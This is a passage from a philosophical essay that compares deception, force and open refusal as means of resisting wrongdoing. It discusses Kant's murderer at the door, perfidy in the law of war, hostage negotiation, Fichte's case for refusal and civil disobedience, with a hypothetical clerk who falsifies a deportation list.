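Mahon's claim that deception is always wrong rests mainly on a view he shares with Korsgaard, that people must be able to agree to how we treat them. Deception seems to fail this test, and so does coercion, since someone who agrees to be taken away isn't being kidnapped.

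Mahon then argues that coercion can pass after all. Everyone can agree that if they or anyone else threaten innocent lives and only force will stop them, others may use force against them and even kill them. Mahon cites in support the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that people can treat someone with extreme hostility and still treat him as a person. Mahon says deception has no such defence. Nobody can agree to be deceived about a particular matter, because he would then know the truth about it. Nobody can agree to be deceived in general either, because agreeing would destroy the trust that deception needs.

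But Mahon gives force an easier test than deception. He asks whether people could agree in advance to a general rule about force, while he objects to deception mainly because nobody can agree to a particular lie. If we ask whether a gunman agrees to a particular shot fired at him, force fails too. He is shooting at the police because he does not agree, and he has none of the power over events that Korsgaard thinks agreement requires.

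Deception seems acceptable if we ask instead whether people could agree to a general rule. They can agree that if anyone, themselves included, sets out to commit murder, others may lie to him about where his victim is. They can accept this rule without knowing which statement will later be false. Similarly, voters can support unmarked police cars, which still catch speeding drivers although everyone knows they exist. Mahon's worry about trust applies to a general permission to deceive, but a rule about would-be murderers leaves people free to trust each other in ordinary life.

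Such a rule may not work against every murderer. Korsgaard's own argument for permitting the lie depends on the murderer hiding his purpose. *Lying, Deception and Kant* objects that this rules out lying to the Gestapo, who know that everyone knows why they are asking whether there are Jews in a house. The essay accepts that some lies are forbidden even though many people think they are a duty.

The rule about murderers can survive this objection. Households that are hiding nobody will truthfully answer "no", so officers who expect lies cannot tell which answers are false and have to search anyway. A refusal to answer, however, might give the family away. A false answer can therefore protect people even when it convinces nobody, and people can agree to a rule permitting it without assuming that it will always fool the Gestapo.

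Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher, questions whether it matters that nobody can consent to a lie when it is told. In *What We Could Rationally Will*, Parfit (2002) imagines that you ask him whether a man called Grey committed a murder. Grey did, and unless Parfit lies, you will come to believe it and be unable to hide your belief from Grey, who will murder you to protect himself. If Parfit told you the truth, you could reasonably complain as you died that he should have lied. He could not have asked for your consent without ruining the lie, but he calls this problem "merely technical", since you could consent and then forget the conversation if you were able to erase particular memories.

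Parfit thinks the same is true of force. Before anaesthetics, patients could agree in advance to be held down during surgery, even though they might beg the surgeon to stop once it began. He therefore reads Kant's test as being about reasons. Under his *Rational Consent Principle*, it is wrong to treat people in ways they could not rationally consent to if they knew the relevant facts.

The lie about Grey helps the person who hears it, while a lie to a murderer works against his aims. But Parfit thinks people can rationally consent to some things that don't benefit them. If rescuers could save either your leg or a stranger's life, he thinks you could rationally choose the stranger's life, because you have reason to care about other people. By the same reasoning, a person could agree in advance that others should lie to him if he ever sets out to kill someone. If they would otherwise shoot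 him, he also has a selfish reason to agree.

Korsgaard would object that what matters is whether the person actually had the chance to decide. A borrower who falsely promises to repay a loan wrongs the lender even if she would have given him the money. This objection is strong in the lender's case, because she had the right to decide what happened to her money, but weak in the murderer's, because he never had the right to decide whether his victim should live.

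Other Kantians have tried to allow some uses of both force and deception. Japa Pallikkathayil objected in 2010 that a test of possible consent forbids too much, including force used in self-defence, law enforcement and punishment. Kahn (2014), in *Defending the possible consent interpretation from actual attacks*, replies with Onora O'Neill's version of the test, which applies only to a person's fundamental principle and not to every intentional aspect of what she does. Someone who fights off an attacker need not be acting on a fundamental principle of using force, and someone who plans a surprise party or lies to a Nazi need not be acting on one of deceiving people.

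Kahn admits that this may sound like sophistry, since it lets people redescribe their principles until they pass. But if the reply works for force, it also works for deception. Mahon needs a reason to excuse force but not deception, and his argument about agreement does not provide one.

### Betz's fugitive

Mahon also relies on a case from Betz, the critic who reconstructed Bok's argument. The police have surrounded a house where a fugitive murderer is hiding. If he refuses to surrender, they may storm the house, and if he fights back, they may kill him. But Betz says they may not lure him out by falsely promising that he won't be charged with murder if he surrenders. Betz concludes that the right to kill the fugitive does not give the police a right to lie to him.

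Mahon finds the case persuasive and thinks that even people who accept some lies should too. If Betz's verdict is correct, it is striking, because the lie would harm the fugitive far less than a bullet would.

One difficulty is that the lie and the killing would happen at different times. The police may kill the fugitive once he fights back and endangers their lives, but they would tell the lie earlier, while he is still sitting inside and they may not yet kill him. For a fair comparison, suppose that he is about to shoot a hostage, and an officer can stop him either by killing him or by falsely shouting that the charges have been dropped. It is much harder to believe that the officer must shoot rather than lie. Mahon suggests that the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, who opposes lying to hostage-takers, might accept even this conclusion, at least where a lie and a killing are the only ways to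 end a stand-off.

The content of the lie also matters. The police are in effect making a false promise of immunity on behalf of the state that will prosecute the man once he gives himself up. Other lies would promise him nothing. An officer might shout that 50 police are outside when there are five, or a detective might come to the door dressed as a courier. If the police may storm the house, it is hard to see why they may not try either trick first.

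Several of the philosophers Mahon draws on treat false promises as a special case. Babić holds that a promise gives the other person something that becomes his, so breaking it takes that from him, while a lie as such need not violate any right. According to Mahon, Shiffrin allows people to lie to a would-be murderer about where his victim is, unless they have first promised him that they are telling the truth.

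Betz's own theory makes the case less useful to Mahon. Betz accepts Grotius's narrow definition of a lie and calls deception morally neutral when it violates no right to the truth. He can therefore say that lying is never permissible and still allow the friend to mislead the murderer. On this theory, the fugitive case shows at most that even a murderer has a right to honest answers about whether the state will prosecute him, not that deceiving him is generally worse than killing him.

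Some hostage negotiators defend Betz's verdict by saying that they need people to trust them. This objection concerns the lie's later effects and does not depend on how deeply the lie wrongs the fugitive.

Unlike the police, the clerk who hands in a false list offers nobody anything in return for surrender. The clerk may have promised to keep accurate records, and would then be breaking a promise as well as deceiving superiors. But such a promise hardly obliges anyone to help with wrongful deportations.

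### Pallikkathayil's account of when deception is permissible

Pallikkathayil replaces the test of possible consent with a different account of treating someone merely as a means. As Kahn summarises it, a person does this if and only if she violates another's rights or acts in a way that expresses a denial of the other's equal standing as a human being. People's rights are indeterminate until they live together under a legal system, which settles what their rights are and enforces them.

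On this account, deceiving someone is wrong only if it violates their rights or treats them as less than an equal. Pallikkathayil points out that Kant, in his later work on law, lets people say what they like, true or false, unless it bears directly on a matter of right. A seller who lies about the terms of a contract violates the buyer's rights. A manager who gives a woman a false reason for not promoting her, because he thinks women can't handle the real one, may not violate any legal right, but he treats her as less than an equal.

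The account appears to permit the friend's lie. The murderer has no right to know where his victim is, and preventing him from killing someone does not imply that he counts for less than anyone else. What the account implies about Betz's fugitive would depend on the law. If an official offer of immunity binds the prosecutor, a fake offer plausibly violates the fugitive's rights, while shouting that there are 50 officers outside probably does not. These results are more believable than a ban on all deception. They also come from asking the same two questions about lies as about force, without ranking either above the other in advance.

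But the account has a problem when the person lying is resisting the state. If the legal system determines what rights people have, an unjust government can write the law to suit itself. The clerk's superiors may have a legal right to an accurate list, while the 20 people on it have no legal right to stay. Deporting them might still deny their equal standing, which would make the order wrong, but that would not by itself cancel the superiors' right to an accurate list.

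Pallikkathayil could reply that a government which deports people wrongfully does not secure anyone's rights, or that an official cannot have a right to information he needs to carry out an injustice. Both are plausible, and either would allow the false list. But both require an account of when unjust laws stop determining people's rights. Without one, we can't tell from her two conditions what the clerk may do.

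### Ranking by harm and ranking by wrong

An act harms someone if it makes her worse off, and wrongs her if it violates something she is owed. The two often go together, but not always. Korsgaard imagines that someone steals your voter registration card and votes in your place for the candidate you would have chosen. The result is the same, but the thief has still wronged you, because the vote was yours to cast.

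The less harmful of two acts can also be the more wrongful one. In an example from White, a supervisor may threaten to fire an employee who does not hand in his reports on time, but may not threaten to slash his tyres, even if losing his job would hurt him more.

Mahon holds the harm equal because he is ranking deception and coercion by how much they wrong people. If the necessity requirement counts only harm, his ranking never affects which means it allows. When a lie and a threat do equal harm, the requirement gives no reason to prefer either. When one does more harm, the requirement rules it out, even if the other wrongs the victim more.

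His ranking can matter if the requirement also counts wrongs. Suppose that a lie and some use of force are equally likely to succeed. Write *H* for the harm that each does and *W* for how seriously each wrongs its target, measured on the same scale. Deception is then the graver means only if

*W*(deception) − *W*(force) > *H*(force) − *H*(deception).

Mahon's arguments, if they succeed, show that lying to the murderer wrongs him more than force does, but not how much more. If the friend could get rid of him with a shove, the harm of force would be roughly a bruise, and even a small difference in wrong would make the lie worse. This could explain why Korsgaard thinks it "cleaner" to kick him off the porch. If the friend would have to kill him, the lie would be worse only if the difference in wrong outweighed a death. It is hard to believe that being misled wrongs the murderer that much, particularly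 when he would prefer the lie.

Mahon could refuse to weigh force against deception and instead ban all deception. This would directly rank force ahead of deception, but the ban depends on his argument that nobody can agree to be deceived, which fails if we test force and deception in the same way. Even Babić, who thinks an extorted lie is still wrong, allows that competing duties, such as helping a friend in danger, may be stronger.

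An attacker might also lose his claim not to be deceived, just as he loses his right against necessary and proportionate force. If he does, neither the lie nor the force wrongs him, and both *W* terms are zero. Mahon's ranking would then make no difference to how people may treat the attacker. Babić disagrees, because he holds that even drastic force can be right in self-defence but a lie never can. He would have to explain why a man who attempts murder can lose his right to life but not his claim to an honest answer.

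Mahon's view is more persuasive when applied to people who have done nothing to lose their rights. Suppose the clerk can keep the deportation list from leaving the building either by locking a night porter in a storeroom for an hour or by telling him that the ministry has cancelled the collection, so that he sends the courier away. The porter does not know what the list is for, and neither course would frighten him, injure him or get him into trouble, so the harm is equal. Either way, the clerk takes a decision away from him. But if the porter is locked in, he knows that someone is stopping him and can shout for help, whereas if he is deceived, he unknowingly carries out the clerk's plan. That is some reason to prefer locking him in, though not enough if he has a weak heart and confinement could harm him.

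## The view that deception is worse because it damages later dealings

If the porter learns that the clerk lied about the cancelled collection, he may not believe the next colleague who truthfully tells him that a courier isn't coming. His distrust would then harm people who had no part in the deception. Locking him in the storeroom would make him angry but give him no reason to doubt what people tell him. If deception often damages trust like this, it may be a worse means of resistance than its effect on the person deceived suggests.

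### Kant's essay as a claim about law

Kant gave the most uncompromising version of this argument in his reply to Constant, *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797). He considers only statements that a person cannot avoid making. In his example, a murderer asks a man whether the friend he is pursuing is in the man's house. Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'*, explains that the man can't keep quiet because the murderer threatens to kill him too unless he says yes or no. Kant thinks that even then a lie weakens the trust behind contracts, so it always injures someone, "if not another individual, yet mankind generally".

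Varden (2010), in *Kant and Lying to the Murderer at the Door*, argues that Kant's essay belongs to his philosophy of law, which deals with what people may force each other to do. On her reading, his claim that a lie damages later dealings is neither a prediction nor a claim about ethics. It would be hard to believe as a prediction, because nobody will refuse to sign a lease just because a stranger once lied to a murderer.

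In that philosophy, as Babić also noted, a lie as such violates nobody's rights, because the hearer is free to doubt it. Varden finds exceptions for defamation and for lies told while negotiating a contract, but the friend's lie to the murderer is neither. It is wrong only "formally", meaning that it is inconsistent with a world of rightful dealings, in which people can make contracts or ask for directions. Kant thinks this formal wrong is worse than an injustice to one individual.

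On Varden's reading, Kant mainly wants to settle how a court should treat the friend. If the friend tells the truth, only the murderer is punishable for what happens next. If he lies, he makes the murderer act on false information and shares responsibility for the results, much as someone who gives a stranger false directions shares responsibility if the stranger is robbed on the way. But if the friend and the fugitive agree on the lie beforehand and the fugitive then runs into the street, the fugitive has taken that risk himself.

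This rule doesn't make lying worse than force. A friend who shoots at the murderer and hits a neighbour has also intervened, and a court may hold him responsible too.

Timmermann agrees that the essay is about law but calls its argument about contracts "woefully inadequate". He traces it to a pamphlet that the theologian Johann David Michaelis published in 1750. Kant assumes that any permission to lie would ruin contracts, because he thinks that a principle with exceptions is no longer universal. But the argument fails for the same reason as Mahon's worry about trust, since a permission to lie only to would-be murderers doesn't affect ordinary dealings. Courts already refuse to enforce contracts signed at gunpoint, and people still trust other contracts.

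### When the liar is an official

Varden's reading is harsher on the registry clerk than on the friend. She thinks a lie told to a public authority, or by its officials about their work, wrongs everyone, because the authority acts for everyone, and is a crime that the state may punish. The clerk is an official who lies to other officials about official business. If the ministry is part of a genuine public authority, the false list is a form of corruption, because the clerk puts a private judgement in place of the public one.

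But Varden counts a government as a public authority only if it protects the rights of everyone born on its land. The Nazi regime denied those rights to Jews and other groups, and she argues that it became what Kant called barbarism, or power without freedom and law. In her view, nobody had a duty to be truthful to its officers, and lying to them or killing them did not wrong them.

This partly answers a question Pallikkathayil's account left open, namely when unjust laws stop determining people's rights, but cases in the middle remain hard. Suppose the clerk's government wrongfully deports 20 people but otherwise runs fair courts and pays pensions to everyone. Under Varden's test, it is unclear whether the clerk is deceiving a public authority or a gang that has taken over its offices.

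### Trust between enemies

Kant has a more plausible argument about trust in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), his proposal for ending war between states. One of its rules forbids a state at war to do anything that would make mutual confidence impossible once peace comes. His examples are using assassins or poisoners, breaking the terms of a surrender, and inciting treason in the enemy state. Like Vattel, he argues that "some confidence in the character of the enemy must remain" even in war, or neither side could make peace and the war would end in extermination. He also condemns using spies, because he expects states to keep using them after the war.

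Kant identifies a specific later dealing, the peace treaty, that a betrayal could prevent. But his rule does not rank deception as worse than force. His list includes poisoning and assassination, which are ways of killing people, and omits feints and ambushes, which armies use constantly. The rule separates acts that destroy the trust needed for peace from acts that don't, and both groups include force and deception.

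Shiffrin (2019), in *Lying, Reciprocity, and Free Speech*, extends the concern to conflicts between individuals. She argues that adversaries can settle a conflict without violence only if each can rely on the other's statements to show what he thinks, and that they need this reliance most at the height of the conflict. A liar acts on a motive that, if it were public, would make it irrational to believe her. For Shiffrin, lying is wrong because it misuses this channel of communication, not because it produces a false belief, so even a lie that fools nobody is wrong.

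Shiffrin's critic Kate Greasley objects that this is at best an argument for lying convincingly, since a lie that nobody discovers leaves everyone's trust intact. Shiffrin replies that people who have been deceived may go on trusting the liar but no longer have good grounds to, so her argument does not depend on what happens after a particular lie.

That reply saves her objection to undiscovered lies, but it changes the objection. If the lie remains secret and the parties make peace, it has made their trust less well founded but has not damaged their later dealings. This may still be a wrong, but a resister comparing means would need to know how serious it is, and could no longer judge that by the damage to a peace treaty.

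Shiffrin does allow the friend to say something false about where the victim is. Her reason is that telling the murderer the truth would make the friend complicit in the murder, not that the murderer has forfeited a right to the truth. Nobody should therefore presume that the friend's answer on that subject is truthful. She calls this a *justified suspended context*. Etiquette creates other such contexts, as when someone reassures a nervous guest.

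Shiffrin's permission is narrow. According to Simpson's review of her 2014 book *Speech Matters*, she would not let the friend volunteer an elaborate story, or pretend to help the murderer while working against him. She especially opposes lying to a wrongdoer about how he could make amends, because his return to the moral community depends on people he has reason to trust. She also thinks that some promises made under duress are binding, since they give enemies a way to begin rebuilding relations.

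The limit on stories could get the victim killed. A murderer who doubts a bare "he isn't here" might believe that the man left for the station an hour ago. If the friend may tell the first falsehood to prevent a murder, it is hard to see why he may not add the second for the same reason.

### The line in the law of war

The modern law of war protects trust between enemies without forbidding them to lie. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, permits *ruses*, which mislead the enemy without breaking any rule of international law. Its examples are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation.

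The article forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by *perfidy*. A soldier commits perfidy if he leads an enemy to believe that the law protects the enemy, or obliges the enemy to protect him, and intends to betray that belief. Examples include pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian.

An army is allowed to broadcast false orders on the enemy's radio frequency, which is plainly lying. A soldier who stays motionless among the wounded and then shoots an approaching medic has said nothing false, but he has killed by perfidy. The difference is in who suffers later. False orders make the enemy check its orders more carefully, while a false surrender may lead soldiers to shoot the next men who raise their hands, including men who really are surrendering.

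Watts (2014) writes in *Law-of-War Perfidy* that even one act of perfidy can permanently end the possibility of humanitarian exchange between two sides. "Permanently" seems too strong, since armies have gone on taking prisoners after false surrenders, but the danger is real. Watts also quotes the eighteenth-century Dutch jurist Cornelius van Bynkershoek, who thought every deceit against an enemy lawful except perfidy. Bynkershoek reasoned that when someone makes a promise to an enemy, the two stop being enemies as far as that promise is concerned.

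States have protected this trust less fully than the argument would justify. *Treachery and Perfidy*, a US Army training text, notes that Article 37 of the protocol forbids only perfidy that leads to death, injury or capture, because the International Committee of the Red Cross could not win support for a complete ban. Sources disagree even about capture. The Red Cross's study of customary law includes it, but the US military's manual mentions only killing and wounding, according to *Perfidy and ruses of war*, a page from CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre linked to NATO. Watts thinks this narrowing protects good faith between combatants too little. However, a separate article forbids improper use of the red cross emblem and the flag of truce, even if no one is hurt.

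Article 37 treats killing by perfidy as worse than ordinary killing in battle. This compares killing plus betrayal with killing alone, so it does not show that lawyers consider betrayal alone worse than force.

In 2008, Colombian soldiers posing as a humanitarian mission freed 15 hostages from the FARC guerrillas and captured two guerrillas without firing a shot. Capturing an enemy this way looks like perfidy under the Red Cross's wider definition, although Protocol I itself governs wars between states. Almost all governments and human rights organisations accepted the operation. They may have been right, since an armed assault could have killed the hostages. But their approval of a successful rescue is little evidence of whether guerrillas later became more suspicious of real aid workers, who would be harmed by that suspicion.

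### Promises to hostage-takers

The hostage negotiators who defend Betz's verdict on the false promise of immunity face the same problem on a smaller scale. A negotiator may have to agree to dozens of small exchanges during a siege, such as food for the release of a child. If the hostage-taker catches one lie, he may refuse the next exchange. A false promise of immunity carries a further risk, because he is certain to discover the lie when prosecutors charge him, and later hostage-takers may hear about it.

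Negotiators can judge the first danger well because they can watch a hostage-taker react. Their testimony is weaker evidence about the second, because they seldom know what a hostage-taker has heard about earlier sieges, and nobody can observe how a siege would have ended if the negotiator had chosen differently. Comparing sieges with and without lies would not easily settle the matter either, because negotiators may lie mainly when honest talk is already failing.

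The size of the effect matters. Suppose that a false promise raises the chance of saving the hostages by *g*. Let *q* be the chance that news of it spreads, and *d* the amount by which that news lowers the chance of success in each of *n* later sieges with the same number of hostages. The lie costs more lives than it saves if

*q* × *n* × *d* > *g*.

Suppose the false promise raises the chance of success in the current siege by ten percentage points, but news of it is certain to spread and lowers the chance in each later siege by one point. The lie then does more harm than good after ten later sieges, or after 100 if there is only a 10% chance that the news spreads. So a police force that will handle many sieges has a stronger reason to keep its word than the friend, who will probably never meet another murderer.

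### An order within deception

Some forms of deception put much more trust at risk than others. The clerk could use any of the following, listed roughly from mildest to gravest.

| Form | What the clerk might do | What others may stop relying on |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Says nothing about a second copy of the files | Nothing the clerk has said |
| Misleading conduct | Covers the desk with unfinished work to suggest a backlog | Appearances in the office |
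| Lying | Tells a superior that the files are missing | What clerks say |
| False promise | Promises the list by Friday if the police stay away, intending never to deliver it | Agreements that could settle a dispute |
| Abuse of a protected signal | Smuggles out the files in a van marked with a red cross | Markings that protect the sick and wounded |

The argument from later dealings barely applies to concealment. Kant's rule covers only statements that a person cannot avoid, and Shiffrin insists that people must be free to keep their thoughts private. The argument is weak against misleading conduct, because observers usually know that they are drawing their own conclusions. It applies to lies, but how strongly depends on who discovers them and what those people will need to believe later. It is strongest against false promises and the abuse of protected signals, because enemies need reliable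 promises and signals to stop fighting or to spare the helpless.

The order is only rough. Michaelis recommended telling the murderer the truth because the murderer would take it for a lie. A friend who followed this advice to mislead the murderer would deceive him without lying, and the murderer would have little reason to trust the friend afterwards. Deceptive conduct can also be as grave as the worst betrayal, as when a soldier pretends to be wounded.

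The false list is harder to classify. It is a written lie, but official records also resemble protected signals, because strangers depend on them without knowing who wrote them. A court, for example, may use the register to decide an inheritance. The clerk can reduce this damage by falsifying only the list sent to the ministry and leaving the register accurate.

### Whether force does less damage

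Damage to later dealings counts against deception only if the alternative would damage them less, and force often damages them more. Simpson points out that if people can rebuild relations with someone who has attacked them, they can surely rebuild them with someone who has tricked them. He thinks that Shiffrin has found good reasons not to deceive murderers, but that an emergency can override those reasons.

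Shiffrin's concern for the wrongdoer's rehabilitation strengthens the objection. A murderer who discovers that the friend lied may find it harder to trust people, but if the friend shoots him dead, he cannot be rehabilitated. Varden's account does not favour force either. She thinks resistance fighters who killed Nazis did not wrong them but still did wrong in general, because they acted violently where rightful dealings had become impossible. She sees this as one reason many of them later found their actions hard to live with. If lying and killing are both wrong in general, that wrong alone cannot make lying the worse means.

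Open refusal damages later dealings much less than deception does. A clerk who refuses openly gives the ministry no reason to doubt what clerks say and may give it a reason to believe them.

The people the ministry persecutes may still depend on the clerk's honesty, even if its officials have no claim to it. Clerks might sometimes save someone by truthfully reporting that he is a citizen and was listed by mistake. If the ministry discovers the false list, it may stop believing such reports. This possibility weakens the defence that the ministry has already destroyed any trust worth protecting.

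The clerk's calculation can include this harm. The false list was expected to save ten more people than open refusal. If there is a 50% chance that the ministry discovers it, and discovery would lead to 20 further wrongful deportations, the expected harm is ten deportations and the list only just passes. But burning the files openly would certainly alert the ministry. If it then tightened its control of other registries, and this also led to 20 further deportations, the fire would do 23 units of harm (20 for the deportations and three for the lost records) to save 11 more people than refusal would.

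## The view that open refusal comes before any lie

Some philosophers and political leaders prefer open refusal to lying, and not only because refusal damages trust less. They think a person who faces an unjust demand should refuse it openly, and that people who lie have usually overlooked refusal or been afraid of it.

### Fichte's answer to the murderer

The German philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte, who began as a follower of Kant, stated the boldest version of this view in his *System of Ethics* (1798). In *Getting at the Root of Evil*, Nisenbaum (2025) reconstructs his position and partly defends it.

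In Fichte's version of the case, an enemy with a drawn sword is chasing a man, who hides near you, and the enemy asks you where he is. Defenders of lying assume that you must tell him either the truth or a lie. Fichte replies that you can tell him you owe him no answer, that he seems to intend something evil, and that he should give it up voluntarily. Fichte says you should add that otherwise you will defend the man at the risk of your life.

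Fichte objects to the lie because of its effect on the murderer himself, whereas Kant was concerned with the trust behind contracts. Fichte thinks we have a duty to promote other people's *formal freedom*, their capacity to step back from their impulses, consider what they could do, and choose on that basis. People need accurate information to use this capacity, so a lie interferes with it. If a lie sends the murderer home, he does the right thing by mistake, not "out of love for the good".

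Fichte also believes that people do evil because they fail to reflect. On Nisenbaum's reading, the murderer therefore needs a *summons*, an appeal to use his freedom well. She imagines that he is chasing a man who owes him money. If he meets someone who stays truthful and cares what becomes of him, he might calm down, see that killing the debtor won't recover the debt, and propose a repayment plan. This would save the victim and make the murderer a better man, while a lie could only save the victim.

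Fichte's duty of truthfulness covers more than not lying. Bacin (2021), in *My Duties and the Morality of Others*, explains that it includes telling people truths that bear on what they are doing, even if they haven't asked. This makes it awkward for Fichte to say that you owe the murderer no answer. Bacin reads him as saying that you should in the first place tell the murderer the truth, trusting that he can improve, and that talking him out of the murder is an alternative. A friend who told the truth would give away the hiding place and then have to hope to persuade the murderer not to kill. Refusing to answer is much better than telling him the truth, and Nisenbaum defends refusal.

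### Fear, persuasion and force

Fichte's case for refusal relies on the claims that refusal is available, that it may change the murderer's mind, and that a lie looks necessary only because we fear for ourselves.

Someone willing to accept the consequences can nearly always refuse to answer. Even if the murderer threatens to kill the friend unless he says yes or no, the friend can still refuse. But he needs a response that protects the man in the house, and being able to refuse doesn't show that refusing will protect that man.

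Fichte considers what happens if the murderer attacks the friend who is protecting the hidden man. He says the hidden man should come to the friend's aid, neighbours may arrive, and the justice of the cause will give the friend strength. In the worst case the friend dies, and then no longer has a duty to protect anyone. This settles what the friend is responsible for, but it leaves the hidden man unprotected, because the murderer can now search the house.

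To test the claim about fear, suppose the registry clerk retires tomorrow and already has a visa for another country, so the clerk would lose nothing by refusing. A colleague could still draw up the real list, so the false one would still be expected to save ten more people than refusing. The clerk therefore has a reason to lie even without fear.

Still, Fichte is right that someone who would suffer for refusing has a motive to exaggerate how useless refusal would be. A person about to lie for someone else's sake can ask whether the lie would still seem necessary if refusing were safe. If it would not, Fichte's charge of cowardice is fair.

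Whether a refusal might change the murderer's mind depends on who he is. An enraged creditor may well calm down. A policeman ordered to search the street has less freedom to change his mind, and if he does, his superiors can send someone else. Nisenbaum raises this difficulty herself and accepts that Fichte's advice may look hopelessly naive if the person at the door is a Nazi officer looking for Jews.

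Nisenbaum's defence draws on the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who reported on the 1961 trial of Adolf Eichmann, one of the main organisers of the Holocaust. Arendt connected his crimes with an inability to think. In his notes, Eichmann described a life of taking orders as comfortable because it requires so little thought. Nisenbaum argues that if thoughtlessness is the root of evil, a lie can only thwart or deflect an evildoer, and only an appeal to reflect can address the cause. She grants that such appeals will sometimes fail.

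Arendt's diagnosis may be right about Eichmann, but it gives little support to Fichte's advice. A man who has avoided thinking for years is unlikely to start because a stranger challenges him on a doorstep. The man in the house also needs someone to stop the murderer tonight, whatever might reform the murderer in the long run. If the lie works, the murderer goes away alive, and the friend or anyone else can still try to reform him later. He may resent the lie if he learns of it, but he will surely be no harder to reform than if he had killed someone.

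Fichte's willingness to fight creates a further problem. He forbids using beatings or imprisonment to influence another person's will, because formal freedom requires control of one's body as well as accurate information. Yet he tells the friend to defend the victim, presumably by force if necessary. He could say that parrying a sword only stops an act, while a lie corrupts the judgement behind it. But if saving a life can justify interfering with the murderer's body, Fichte needs to explain why it can't justify lying to him.

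Nisenbaum notes that Fichte may regard truthfulness as absolute only when it competes with personal advantage, not when it competes with the duty to preserve life. The friend would then have to compare the two duties. Fichte avoids the comparison by insisting that the duties don't conflict at the door. He could be confident of this partly because he believed in a morally governed world, in which a truthful act always contributes to a good end, even if nobody can see how. A reader without that belief has to consider that the friend may refuse, fight and lose.

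### Openness in political resistance

Fichte wants to change one man's mind. Political writers who favour openness usually have a larger audience in view.

In *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, Rawls defines civil disobedience as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law, usually aimed at changing a law or policy. Those who engage in it act openly and give fair notice because they are appealing to the majority's sense of justice, much as a public speaker does. Openness is also evidence of sincerity. Onlookers can't easily tell whether a lawbreaker is acting on principle or for gain, but they have good reason to believe it is principle if she breaks the law in full view and accepts the punishment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* (2007), the philosopher Hugo Bedau, on whom Rawls drew, thought it usually essential to a dissenter's purpose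 that both the government and the public know what she intends to do.

This doesn't mean that openness ranks above secrecy for resisters in general. Rawls limits his theory to nearly just democratic societies and to citizens who accept their constitution. He calls it *conscientious evasion* when people secretly broke laws requiring the return of escaped slaves, and he doesn't condemn it. A family hiding an escaped slave isn't appealing to the majority, so Rawls's reasons for openness don't apply to them.

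Mohandas Gandhi, who led mass campaigns against British rule in India, rejected secrecy much more broadly. *Sabotage and Secrecy* reports a 1946 conversation with a friend who thought that organised secrecy might help the independence movement. The friend pointed out that secret resisters need not lie, since they could face the consequences boldly and decline to answer questions at their trials. Gandhi replied that no secret organisation, however big, could do any good. He said that resisters use secrecy to build a wall of protection around themselves, and that non-violence, as he understood it, does without such protection. He added that only "open truthful means" could organise a vast population that tyranny had crushed for centuries.

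Like Fichte, Gandhi was suspicious of fear. In a 1918 remark that appears in *Truth and Nonviolence*, he said that even a man who refuses to reply because he is afraid violates a vow of non-violence. So he would not have accepted every refusal as better than a lie, even though a man who refuses to reply deceives nobody.

Gene Sharp, an American scholar of non-violent struggle, opposed secrecy for practical reasons. He argued that the political police often discover secret plans anyway, and that secrecy spreads fear within a movement, reduces the number of people who can join, and leads members to suspect each other of being informers. Openness, he thought, makes a movement look powerful. But Sharp did not rule out deception. He accepted that resisters to a dictatorship need secrecy for some purposes, such as printing underground newspapers and gathering intelligence, and his list of 198 non-violent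 methods includes false identities, disguised disobedience and politically motivated counterfeiting.

Sharp also doubted that open resistance often works in the way Fichte hoped. He called it *conversion* when suffering or argument wins opponents over to the resisters' side, and thought it rare. More often, resistance works because so many people withdraw their cooperation that the rulers can't carry on as before. A movement has good reason to act openly, since it needs to attract large numbers. But a friend alone at the door, or a clerk whom the ministry can quickly replace, doesn't have those numbers and would have to rely on conversion.

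### Acting in secret and owning up afterwards

Giving notice of an act can also make it fail. If anti-nuclear activists announce that they are about to enter a military base, guards will stop them at the fence and nobody will hear their message. The legal theorist Kent Greenawalt and the philosophers Kimberley Brownlee and William Scheuerman therefore allow civil disobedience to be covert and anonymous at first, as long as those responsible later come forward, according to the newer version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*. Others, including Candice Delmas, call covert acts uncivil but don't assume that they are unjustified.

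Edward Snowden is the standard example. In 2013 he leaked classified documents about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. He had copied them in secret, and could hardly have done so openly. He then identified himself and publicly explained why he had leaked them. Scheuerman and Brownlee count this as civil disobedience. Rawls would probably have disagreed, because he expected people who commit civil disobedience to accept the legal consequences, and Snowden was already abroad when he identified himself.

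Owning up restores much of what secrecy takes away. The authorities learn who acted and why, the public can judge the reasons, and any false belief the resister created doesn't last. It also answers Fichte's charge of cowardice, since the resister eventually faces the authorities. But it can't fully answer his objection to lying, because the people the resister deceived had to act on false information in the meantime.

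Whether a resister can own up depends on when the danger passes. Snowden needed secrecy only until journalists had the documents. The clerk could hand in the false list, wait until the 20 have crossed the border, and then explain what happened in a letter to a newspaper, which would be more honest than keeping quiet for good. But if another 20 names arrive each month, by confessing the clerk would protect nobody on the later lists and would show the ministry what to look for. Greenawalt makes the related point that punishment can prevent dissenters from helping others again. A resister who can still save people therefore has a reason to delay coming forward, possibly for years.

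### What a refusal gives away

A refusal to answer can give away a hidden person, and how much it reveals depends on what other people do.

Suppose the police question 100 households, one of which is hiding a fugitive and refuses to answer. If five others also refuse, on principle, the police have six houses to search. If 49 others refuse, they have 50. If no others refuse, they have one, and the household could have avoided standing out only by lying.

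Refusal is therefore safer in a community that habitually refuses, and the French village of Le Chambon-sur-Lignon came close to being one. It was mostly Protestant, and its people remembered their ancestors' persecution. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, most Protestants in the area refused to swear an oath to Marshal Pétain, whose Vichy government collaborated with Germany, or to ring church bells in his honour. The village's pastor, the pacifist André Trocmé, recalls in *André Trocmé in His Own Words* (2025) that in 1940 he knew he had to bear witness but did not yet know how.

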